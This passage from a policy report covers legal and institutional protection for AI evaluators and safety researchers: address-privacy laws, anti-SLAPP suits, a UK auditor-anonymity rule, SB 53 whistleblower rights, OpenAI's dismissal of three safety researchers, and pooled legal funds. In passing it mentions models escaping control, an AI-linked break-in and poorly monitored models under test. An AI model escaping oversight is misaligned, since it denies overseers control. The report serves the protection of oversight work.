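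Daniel's Law may be struck down because it is so strict. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked the New Jersey Supreme Court what mental state the law requires. The state court answered that it requires none, and the Third Circuit will now decide whether the law is constitutional, according to Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel’s Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026). First Amendment experts told Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* that the law probably won't survive after this answer. The Third Circuit has meanwhile refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits against data brokers, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

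Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version on 27 October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, reports that the judges thought it restricted speech based on its content and made brokers liable in too many circumstances. New Jersey's law is easier to defend because officials must ask a broker to remove information before suing, which West Virginia did not require. But Clark Hill's lawyers also saw the lack of a knowledge requirement as a weakness in the West Virginia law, and New Jersey's court has now said that its own state's law has no such requirement for claims of actual damages.

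Address laws can also hinder legitimate reporting. Charlie Kratovil, a New Jersey journalist, discovered that New Brunswick's police director lived about two hours' drive from the city, and the city warned him under Daniel's Law not to publish the address. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2025. The court's line between the town and the street address seems reasonable, because he could still report which town the director lived in, and that was enough for his story.

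AI evaluators don't qualify under Daniel's Law, and adding them would extend a law that may not survive. California's Delete Act is more useful to them because it covers every state resident, whatever their job. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask all registered data brokers to delete their information with a single request on a state website. Since August, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days, and the penalty for ignoring one is $200 a day. METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so many of the people most likely to need the system can use it.

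The system doesn't remove public records, such as property deeds, which a chatbot with web access can also search. It is also slower than a harassment campaign, so evaluators would have to file a request before publishing anything controversial. Nobody seems to have measured whether either state's law has reduced threats.

### X's lawsuits against its critics

Anti-SLAPP laws let courts dismiss a lawsuit early if its main purpose is to burden a critic. In California, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a realistic chance of winning. The exchange of evidence normally stops while the judge decides, and a defendant who wins can recover legal fees. Both matter to a small group because gathering evidence is often the most expensive part of a case.

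X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023 over reports that hate speech was spreading on the platform. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, X argued that the researchers had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically. It didn't sue for defamation, which would have required proof that the reports were false. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case eight months later under California's anti-SLAPP law. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. He also thought X might have wanted to dissuade other critics, according to Fortune (2024). X appealed.

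X's case against Media Matters has gone differently. The group had reported that advertisements for companies such as Apple and IBM appeared next to hateful posts, and the companies paused their advertising. X called the report "intentionally deceptive" and sued in Texas in November 2023. Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the suit in August 2024 and set a trial for April 2025 (Newsio, 2024). A year after that date, the two sides were still arguing over documents, and on 23 April 2026 the court ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026).

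Texas also has an anti-SLAPP law, but in 2019 the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled that it doesn't apply in federal courts. Media Matters therefore couldn't use it to end the case quickly, as CCDH had done under California's law. X's claims against the two groups also differed, so the court's location is only part of the explanation. If Media Matters had set up its test accounts to produce unusual pairings of posts and advertisements, a court could reasonably examine how it did so. Federal judges in Texas can also dismiss weak claims without an anti-SLAPP law. One dismissed X's related suit against advertisers in March 2026 because X hadn't shown harm from an antitrust violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026).

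X has also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. In December 2025 a federal appeals court lifted an order that had blocked those cases, because Media Matters had waited too long to request it. The group says it has spent millions of dollars on the dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

An evaluator in California who publishes a critical report on an AI model would probably qualify for the state's anti-SLAPP protection, though a developer might avoid it by suing elsewhere. Many evaluators are also more exposed than CCDH was because they sign access agreements. If an evaluator has published something that an agreement kept confidential, the developer may have a realistic chance of winning, and the case could go ahead even if the developer sued out of revenge.

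These laws also don't help people who receive legal demands without being sued, so they wouldn't have freed Encode from OpenAI's subpoena. Critics have to rely on the First Amendment against the government, as the researchers who challenged the American visa policy did. Media Matters is making a similar argument against a Federal Trade Commission investigation. ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) supports that argument.

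### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

The closest legal precedent for protecting an AI evaluator may be a British rule about company auditors. The rule followed a campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies. In 1997 a television documentary showed the company's staff hitting beagles. The documentary was legitimate scrutiny and led to prosecutions. Two years later, activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close the company.

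SHAC mainly targeted businesses that Huntingdon relied on. It published details of banks, insurers, suppliers and customers, and supporters then visited their employees at home. Some sent hoax bombs, damaged cars or told neighbours that a target was a paedophile. In 2001 attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, with pickaxe handles outside his house.

The bribe-and-threat model explains why this worked so well. A bank with thousands of clients loses little by dropping one, so even a mild threat is enough. Huntingdon could have satisfied the campaigners only by closing, and it held out. The Royal Bank of Scotland withdrew its loan, and the Bank of England had to provide an account because no commercial bank would. The government also arranged insurance after the company's insurance broker left. Huntingdon had to publish audited accounts, so it couldn't easily operate without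 an auditor, but Deloitte & Touche resigned from that role in 2003.

Parliament responded with new offences in the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005. Section 145 makes it an offence to try to harm an animal research organisation by committing or threatening crimes, or civil wrongs that cause loss, where this is likely to make someone break off a contract. Section 146 covers threats meant to make people stop working with such an organisation. Both offences carry up to five years in prison.

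Section 506 of the Companies Act 2006 lets a company leave its auditor's name out of its published accounts, and out of the copy in the public register, if it has reasonable grounds to think that publishing the name would create a serious risk of violence or intimidation. The company must tell the government that it has done so and who the auditor is, so the authorities can still find the person who wrote the report.

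The pharmaceutical industry counted fewer attacks in the second half of the 2000s, and SHAC closed down in 2014. It is hard to credit the new offences with much of this, because yearly totals can't separate their effects from those of other measures introduced around the same time. Huntingdon had won a court order in 2003 that kept protesters away from employees' homes, and a national police unit for such campaigns started work in 2004. A few people did go to prison for the new offences, but SHAC's leaders were sentenced in 2009 to up to 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail, which had been a crime for decades. The most important change was probably that the police assigned enough people to enforce existing laws.

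Civil-liberties groups objected that the 2005 Act gives one industry its own criminal law. A sit-in at a supplier's office is normally a civil matter, but under the Act it could bring a prison sentence if it caused loss and the supplier did business with an animal laboratory. Parliament exempted trade disputes, and simply persuading a supplier to end a contract isn't an offence. Even so, a peaceful campaigner may find it hard to tell in advance which protests are safe, and may give up lawful ones too.

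The two offences don't cover AI evaluators. Section 149 would let a minister extend the offences to protect British evaluators without a new Act, but only after a series of acts against them that would have been crimes if aimed at an animal laboratory. Another part of the 2005 Act already protects evaluators, because it bans harassing anyone at home to make them stop doing something they are entitled to do.

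Section 506 would need changes to suit AI. The audited company decides whether to withhold the auditor's name, so an AI developer with the same power could hide an evaluator's conflict of interest. Critics of METR could raise one investigator's marriage only because they knew who she was. A better rule would let the evaluator ask for anonymity and have a regulator check for conflicts before granting it.

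### What SB 53 protects

None of these laws helps an employee who is threatened by their own company. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the main American law written for employees who report dangers from advanced AI. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law gives different rights to two groups.

Any employee can report a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bans false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company promised to run a test before each release and then skipped it, an employee could report the breach to a government agency and be legally protected from retaliation.

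Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. But the risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it must arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping control. This part of the law would not protect an employee who expected a model to cause 40 deaths, or one who feared that a person would direct a model to carry out an ordinary cyberattack, however large.

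Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these employees, update them monthly on the status of their reports, and brief the board every quarter. These requirements make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning.

These protections don't cover contractors or outside evaluators, even though LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. That is a small sum for a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue. A lawsuit is a larger deterrent, because the employee can win damages and the employer has to show that it had a lawful reason for the dismissal.

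The San Francisco Public Press reports that some early supporters regret how narrow the final law is, and that even under it, many insiders who spoke out in the past could legally have lost their jobs. The Public Press makes the law sound narrower than LawAI does, mainly because it gives less weight to all employees' right to report violations.

Courts have had little chance to settle such questions. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company for retaliation. According to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a post on the website of the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw, xAI dismissed him in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so his case can test California's older whistleblower law but not the new one.

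A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, could fill some of the gaps. LawAI describes it as a bipartisan proposal by Senator Chuck Grassley and six other senators. It would cover independent contractors as well as employees, but it would do little for METR's staff, who work for METR and not for the developer.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

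The researchers give a different account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

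On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the three people the company had dismissed. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and sought a promise not to fire people who share safety information. The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November but could not compel them because their party was in the minority.

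OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. Disappearing messages prevent the company from checking what its staff sent, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, so using them isn't evidence of a leak. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. An AI company needs to keep some information secret, such as how to get around its security, but outsiders can't judge whether the three broke a reasonable rule until OpenAI says what it thinks they shared.

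SB 53 may not help them much even if their account is correct. As safety researchers, they probably belong to the group with the broader rights, but the law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. That list doesn't include METR or Redwood Research. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they could show that they had raised a protected concern inside OpenAI and that the company used their outside contacts as an excuse to punish them.

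This gap matters more now that evaluators work inside AI companies. These evaluators depend on employees to tell them which logs to read and which results look wrong. An employee who tells them this has less legal protection than one who goes to the attorney general, even though the company invited the evaluator in. Legislators could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list of people who can receive a protected report.

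Protecting employees from dismissal doesn't ensure that anyone acts on their warnings. In their letter, the Democrats say two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If so, even an attorney general with subpoena power may need insiders to explain what to ask for.

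### Legal threats and permission to test

Security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's software, have long faced legal threats from the companies whose products they examine. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 112 people, 90 of them security researchers and 22 journalists covering the field. Sixty-nine percent said someone had threatened them or their employer with legal action, though elsewhere the report gives the share who had received a legal threat as about half. The organisers distributed the survey through social media and their websites, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole profession.

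After a legal threat, 63 percent of researchers didn't withdraw or change their work, compared with 85 percent after a threat from criminals, even though some of the criminals' threats were death threats. Legal threats may therefore suppress more research than violent ones. One reason is that many respondents didn't believe the criminals. Only six of the 25 people who received threats of violence found them credible. A lawyer's letter is easier to believe, and it often goes to an employer, who may care less about the finding than the researcher does. Some respondents said their employer had decided to withdraw the work to avoid a lawsuit.

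Only 8 percent of those who faced legal threats reported a lawsuit. But 44 percent of all respondents, including some who had not been threatened, said that fear of threats had affected their work. Anti-SLAPP laws can't help when someone abandons a study before publishing it.

A legal safe harbour would promise researchers in advance that AI companies will not sue them for testing in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies commit not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules on disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for this testing. Suspension matters because a good test of a model's safeguards can look exactly like misuse. To keep abusers from posing as researchers, universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for applicants, or companies could offer an independent appeal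 against suspensions.

The Justice Department adopted a similar policy for security research in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge people under the federal hacking law for testing in good faith. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a future administration could withdraw it. Because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist answers or dangerous medical advice.

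A safe harbour would have helped CCDH, because X's main complaint was about how the group collected its data. It would do less for METR, which tests with the developers' permission under contracts that already define what it may do. It would most help academics and volunteers who have no contract or lawyer.

A developer's promise can't protect an evaluator from lawsuits by third parties. The outsiders in the UK AISI incident had never agreed to the test, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have waived the outsiders' right to sue.

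## Protection by employers, funders and evaluation bodies

Harassment after a doxxing usually peaks within a week, whereas a court may take years to dismiss an abusive lawsuit. During that first week, the target depends mostly on their employer, which can pay for a lawyer or a hotel room the same day if it has already decided who may approve the expense.

### Before an attack

Personal data has to come off the internet before an attack starts, because data brokers can take longer to delete an address than the worst of the attack lasts. Employers can pay a removal service for their staff and anyone who lives with them. PEN America also suggests replacing a public email address with a contact form, using a separate phone number for work, and adding a PIN to the mobile account so that nobody can hijack the number. In Germany, people can also ask for a block on their entry in the residents' register.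 Nobody seems to have measured whether these steps reduce threats. The argument for them is that they make it harder for strangers to find and visit someone's home, although public property records can still reveal the address.

Staff also need to know whom to tell. People often don't report threats. According to NL Times' *Quarter of cops threatened by criminals* (2024), only a fifth of the Dutch police officers who had been threatened reported the crime. The contact should be someone other than the target's manager, who may just want the controversy to end. At Radboud University in the Netherlands, most researchers who had received hate mail or threats were satisfied with how the university handled it, according to Vox's *Are you the victim of hate mail or intimidating phone calls?*, though one had "often felt alone". Satisfaction is a weak measure, because a satisfied researcher may still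 have abandoned the topic.

There is better evidence for a written promise to pay legal costs, because some disinformation researchers shelved finished studies when they couldn't count on having theirs paid. The promise should cover subpoenas as well as lawsuits and continue after an employee leaves, since a developer may sue over an old report. It should also pay for a separate lawyer if the employee wants to publish and the employer wants to settle. This evidence only concerns the harm done without such a promise, and nobody has compared organisations that made one with similar organisations that didn't.

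An evaluation body can protect its findings as well as its staff, for example by storing the draft conclusions before publication and requiring a written technical reason for any later change. A frightened author could still soften the wording, but would have to explain the change to a colleague.

### During and after an attack

Someone other than the target should read the incoming messages. Two colleagues could read 500 in about half a day. They save threats for the police and pass on serious criticism of the work, so that the target can answer it without seeing the abuse. This measure has the best evidence, because a similar screening step worked in the randomised AppealMod experiment on Reddit. But that experiment used software to screen banned users, and it didn't test whether moderators stayed longer. Human readers also need breaks and a way to refuse, or the employer only moves the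 harm from the target to them.

Security can cost more than an individual can afford. Lisa-Maria Kellermayr, an Austrian doctor threatened by opponents of COVID-19 vaccination, spent more than €100,000 on it before her death by suicide in 2022. An employer should therefore set aside money for a hotel, locks or a guard, and authorize one person to spend it without holding a meeting first.

An institution that publicly supports an employee shows the people behind a campaign that it won't give the employee up to end it. In the bribe-and-threat model, that lowers what an attacker can expect to gain. A public statement can also spread the accusation to people who hadn't heard it, so the target should have a veto. *Scicomm-Support* (Wandt and Küter, 2026) lists ignoring the attackers, making a public statement and taking legal action among the possible responses. The statement shouldn't claim that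 the finding is correct or describe all its critics as harassers. "We stand by our colleague, and here are the data" is enough. There seems to be no evidence on how well such statements work.

Paid leave is useful after the worst week of harassment, when the target may be exhausted and the employer may think the problem is over. In the CDC's 2021 survey, PTSD symptoms were more common among health workers who couldn't take time off, though heavy workloads probably explain part of that. Leave should be voluntary, because an evaluator sent home during a dispute may look guilty, and the people who wanted them off the project will have succeeded.

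### Existing support schemes

In November 2022, Dutch universities and research bodies opened SafeScience (WetenschapVeilig), which refers threatened researchers to the right person at their own institution. Leiden University (2024) reports several dozen contacts by mid-2024, and says many other people went directly to a manager or security adviser. Ad Valvas' *Safety measures for threatened scientists* reports that institutions took security measures for 59 people in about a year, one-off for 45 of them and lasting for 14. The measures included taking contact details offline, checking cards at building entrances, filtering messages and moving people to another location. The universities had also agreed to report threats and stalking to the police as standard practice, according to KNAW, the Dutch academy of sciences.

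Fifty-nine is a small number compared with what surveys suggest. In *Attacked, Harassed, Intimidated*, a review written for SafeScience, Mede (2026) reports that 30 to 45 percent of academics have experienced attacks, harassment or threats from the public, as have 50 to 80 percent of scientists who appear in the media. Most of this is much milder than a death threat. Wandt and Küter report that in a representative German survey of about 2,600 scientists, 45 percent had experienced some hostility, but only 2 percent had experienced crimes such as threats of violence. HIIG (2026), a Berlin research institute, also concludes that severe incidents are the exception. At the German rate, a 30-person evaluator would on average have fewer than one employee who had experienced such a crime, so it makes little sense for every small organisation to build its own emergency service.

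Germany's Scicomm-Support shows that a field can share a helpline with little work from each volunteer. Since 2023 it has run a free telephone line, open from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day of the year, that gives researchers advice on communication, law and mental health. Universitetsläraren's *Emergency helpline assists threatened researchers in German-speaking countries* reports that thirty volunteers, mostly from university press offices, staff it, two each week. Each volunteer therefore works three or four weeks a year. AI evaluators could copy this arrangement, although their callers would need advisers who understand confidentiality agreements with developers.

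The Election Official Legal Defense Network (EOLDN) finds free lawyers for American election officials. Its chairs are a former White House counsel to President Obama and a lawyer who represented George W. Bush's campaign, according to EOLDN's *Who We Are*. This makes the network harder to dismiss as partisan. It had more than 6,000 lawyers in June 2024, or more than one for every two local election offices, according to the encyclopedia article *Election Official Legal Defense Network*. After a *New York Times* editorial recommended the network in January 2026, more than 2,000 people donated to it and its parent organisation (EOLDN, *What is the Fulton County raid really about?*, 2026).

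These figures measure what the network can offer, and we can infer little from them about how many officials it has helped or how their cases ended. In one case, Christine Gibbons used the network to contest her dismissal as registrar of Lynchburg, Virginia (Nevins, *Legal network provides pro bono support for election workers*). In July 2026 the network was looking for a criminal lawyer for a former official in Iowa (We The Action, *Need for Iowa Criminal Attorney to Support IA Election Official*, 2026). Both were in trouble with employers or prosecutors, so a scheme that dealt only with anonymous threats would have turned them away. Many large law firms work for AI developers and can't easily act against their own clients, so a similar network for AI evaluators would have to find lawyers without such conflicts before anyone needed them.

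Other schemes mostly offer guidance and training. The US Researcher Support Consortium publishes guidance for researchers and their institutions. Nature's *Harassed?* (2024) describes an American guidebook of this kind and quotes Rebekah Tromble, a researcher who has herself been harassed, as saying that universities have "the primary responsibility to act". PEN America, which also helps scholars directly, gave safety training to more than 1,100 American writers in 2025, including nearly 500 journalists at 12 conferences (PEN America, 2025). In addition, 86 percent of local election officials told the Brennan Center (2026) that security training would be useful. These figures show attendance and demand, but they are not evidence that training works.

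SafeScience comes closest to having an evaluation because outside consultants monitor it, but the published figures only count reports and measures and don't show whether the 59 people felt safer or kept speaking in public. The other four schemes seem to have only descriptions of their services and figures on capacity or attendance. *Prosocial Behavior in the Context of Online Harassment of Scientists* (2026) evaluates a different approach, a social media intervention that encourages bystanders to help, because few do.

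A funder could get better evidence cheaply by paying for data removal at 20 organisations, starting with ten chosen at random. After three months, before covering the other ten, it could search for every employee's address and compare the two groups. Finding out whether fewer people received threats or resigned would take much longer and probably require many more organisations.

### Whose name goes on the report

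If a report omits its authors' names, strangers have no specific person to attack. But readers also can't check whether an author owns shares in the developer, once worked for its rival, or knows anything about the subject. An evaluation body has to choose between these risks before it publishes, because it can't make a name private again once it is published.

| Rule | Who knows the authors | Main benefit | Main weakness |
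| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name everyone | Anyone | Critics can look for conflicts of interest | Strangers can single out a junior author |
| Name authors only to a regulator | The regulator, and usually the developer | Strangers have no target | The public has to trust the regulator's checks |
| Name everyone unless someone shows a threat | Anyone, until a threat appears | Openness is the normal rule | The name may already be public |

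Naming every author suits a field whose independence is disputed, because it lets people ask questions like the one about the METR investigator's marriage. But being on a long list of authors protects people less than it seems to, since an accuser needs only one name and may choose the person with the most embarrassing old posts.

Section 506, the British rule on auditors' names, is one way of disclosing names only to the authorities. For AI, the regulator would have to collect each author's financial interests and close relationships, check them, and publish the conflicts without the names. A statement such as "one of the five authors holds shares in a competitor" would give readers most of what they need. But the field is so small that "one author is married to a director" would immediately identify the person. Legislators would also have to exempt the list of names from open-records requests.

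Secrecy doesn't protect an evaluator from the developer, because a company knows who its embedded evaluators are even if the report doesn't name them. Hiding their names protects them from crowds, but if the company pressured them, the public couldn't see who was affected. Hidden names can also come out suddenly, as happened to Facebook's moderators in 2016, and people who had relied on secrecy may have no other protection ready.

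Dutch police have a strict version of the third rule. NL Times reports that they let officers work anonymously only in extreme cases, though more officers now want to. This keeps most officers accountable by name. But if evaluators report threats as rarely as those officers did, granting anonymity only after a reported threat would miss four out of five people who needed it.

It seems best for the organisation to sign the report as a body and for one senior person who has agreed to the exposure to answer for it in public. The report would name the other authors by default, but any of them could ask an independent reviewer for anonymity before publication, on evidence such as threats after a similar report. The reviewer would first check that author for conflicts of interest, and would publish the number of requests granted. The senior person will attract most of the hostility, so security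 money should go to protecting them first.

We don't know how much credibility a report loses by being unsigned, but this would be easy to test. Researchers could show people the same evaluation with named authors, with no names, or with no names and a regulator's statement on conflicts of interest, and ask how much they trust it. The study should include people who already distrust evaluators, since they are the most likely to dismiss an unsigned report.

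### Sharing the risk

A lawsuit that costs $1 million could close a small evaluator, and few can keep that much in reserve. A pooled legal fund works because most members won't need it in the same year. If 20 organisations each had a 5 percent chance of such a lawsuit every year, they would need $20 million in separate reserves to cover one lawsuit each. Together they would face one lawsuit in an average year, and the chance of more than three would be under 2 percent, so a shared fund of $3 million would nearly always be enough. Each member would pay in $150,000 at the start and about $50,000 a year to replace what the fund spends.

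This calculation assumes that the lawsuits are independent, and the history of disinformation research suggests they may not be. If one company or political movement targeted the whole field, ten members might need the money at once. The fund should include organisations with different opponents, such as academic laboratories and security researchers, and have a large donor who promises to refill it in an emergency. Climate scientists already have a specialised body of this kind, the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, which took part in a 2025 workshop in Berlin on hostility towards researchers (Elephant in the Lab, 2025).

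Members also need to agree in advance on what the fund covers. If it pays for everything, a careless organisation can publish false accusations at the others' expense. If a committee decides case by case, members may abandon a colleague whose finding they dislike. Money from AI developers would help the fund grow, but developers shouldn't vote on who gets a lawyer.

Insurance spreads the risk much more widely than a pooled fund does. Evaluators should check the exclusions, though, because a policy that covers defamation may not cover a subpoena or a claim that the evaluator broke an access agreement, which may be more likely problems. An insurer can also raise its price or drop the evaluator after a harassment campaign starts, and Huntingdon Life Sciences lost its insurance broker during such a campaign. Insurance therefore works better as a supplement to a pooled fund than as a replacement.

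Several organisations can also evaluate a model together and sign one report. An attacker then has to discredit all of them, and each can lend staff if another loses its expert. Their contract should let each partner publish the findings alone, because a rule that everyone must approve makes it easier to block the report. Suppose three organisations each have a 10 percent chance of giving in to pressure, independently of the others. If all three must approve the report, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one blocks it. If any of them can publish alone, pressure succeeds only when all three give in, and the chance of that is 0.1 percent. This second figure is too optimistic, because real organisations often share funders and fears.

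### When security becomes surveillance

Security staff who monitor threats can also end up monitoring critics. Boguslaw's September 2026 article on Anthropic objected to a job advertisement that included "activism", and also described the company's use of an alert service called Samdesk. When organisers moved a protest forward, Samdesk gave Anthropic about an hour's notice, and the company's security staff took a visiting executive to the hotel through a service entrance.

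Avoiding a protest harms nobody, and the protest still took place. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) notes that there is no evidence that Anthropic investigated any of the protesters, reported them to police, or used its own AI for the monitoring. Anthropic's published policy prohibits customers from using its products for predictive policing. The advertisement doesn't describe every activist as a threat.

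Files on individuals deserve more concern. Anthropic didn't answer Boguslaw's questions, but he quotes its July statement to *The Wall Street Journal*: "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". The company said this helps it notice early when someone's behaviour is escalating. According to the newspaper, Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it later reported to police. That is some evidence that Anthropic is tracking people worth worrying about, but the accuracy of the process also depends on how many harmless people Anthropic tracks, and that number isn't public.

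Even an accurate system would flag mostly harmless people, because few critics are dangerous. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 critics, ten of whom are planning violence. A system that identifies 90 percent of those ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag nine dangerous people and about 100 harmless ones.

Reports to police raise the same problem. The Claude user who wrote about attacking Anthropic said on a Friday in August 2026 that he had bought a rifle, and named the chief executive as his target. He later said he had been joking. The company told the police the following Tuesday, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). A spokesperson said, "This is our safeguards process working as intended." Ignoring such a message would be reckless. But Anthropic, citing internal policy, wouldn't show police the messages, so they couldn't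 judge how serious the man was. They hadn't arrested him by early September. Brinsa objects that the company publishes no threshold for such reports. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, expects AI companies to report too many people, because they could be liable if they stayed silent and someone died.

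Other firms also sell this kind of monitoring. Kroll, a large investigations company, offers data centre operators "risk intelligence" that covers activism and labour tensions, according to The American Prospect (2026). Leaked documents show that the State Department has also been monitoring what it calls "militant anti-tech and eco-terrorist movements". Spencer Reynolds, a civil rights lawyer, told a publication quoted by Android Authority that officials could extend the label of anti-tech extremism to lawful opponents of the AI industry. If they did, a company's file on a peaceful protester could have consequences the company did not intend.

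A company can reduce these dangers by opening a file on a person only after a threat, an attempted break-in or an approach to someone's home. The file should record that act and leave out the person's opinions, and the company should delete it after a fixed period unless something else happens. Security staff should keep it from colleagues who handle lobbying, lawsuits and the press. The company could also publish how many files it opened each year, how many people it reported to police, and how many of those faced charges. Embedded evaluators also have reason to want such limits, because they rely on the company's guards but may write reports that embarrass it.

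### A plan for a 30-person evaluator

The table lists measures from the strongest evidence to the weakest, with the cheapest first where the evidence is about equal. All costs are illustrative and assume an evaluation body with 30 staff that spends $9 million a year, or $300,000 per person.

| Measure | Evidence | First-year cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train two people to screen messages | A randomised experiment, in a different setting | $5,000 |
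| Eight weeks of paid leave, shared among targets | A survey that links lack of leave with illness | $46,000 |
| Train a deputy for each of six key skills | Election offices with deputies coped with departures | $104,000 |
| Promise legal cover and join a pooled fund | Researchers without cover shelved finished work | $200,000 |
| Give one employee a tenth of their time as the contact | Users' satisfaction at one university | $30,000 |
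| Agree on a statement of support in advance | Reasoning only | Almost nothing |
| Remove home data for 60 people, including family | Reasoning only | $9,000 |
| Reserve money for hotels and home security | Reasoning only | $20,000 |

The whole plan costs $414,000, or 4.6 percent of the budget, including a one-time payment of $150,000 into the fund. If replacing an experienced evaluator costs $150,000, the plan would have to prevent nearly three departures in the first year to pay for itself, which is unlikely at the rates of harassment and resignation in the older occupations. The expensive part is worth buying mainly because it lets the evaluator publish a finding that a developer might sue over, and a funder who wants such findings should pay for it.

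If the evaluator has only $50,000, it should spend $44,000 on message screening, data removal and the contact's time. Preventing one departure every three years would save enough to cover this. Data removal should start first, at least six weeks before a controversial report comes out, although the evidence for it is weaker than for most of the other measures. The statement costs almost nothing to draft. Until the evaluator can afford the pool, it can ask its main funder for a written guarantee to cover legal costs.

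If a popular account then names the lead author on the day of publication, the contact calls within the hour to ask what the author wants. The two readers take over the author's inbox, save any threats and send technical objections to a colleague who knows the tests. If the author's address is circulating, the contact books a hotel and warns the local police about swatting. The director publishes the statement if the author agrees. Over the next few days, the team answers the best objections in public, corrects any real mistakes and records the technical reason for each correction. When the messages slow down, the author can take leave while a trained deputy carries on with the next evaluation.
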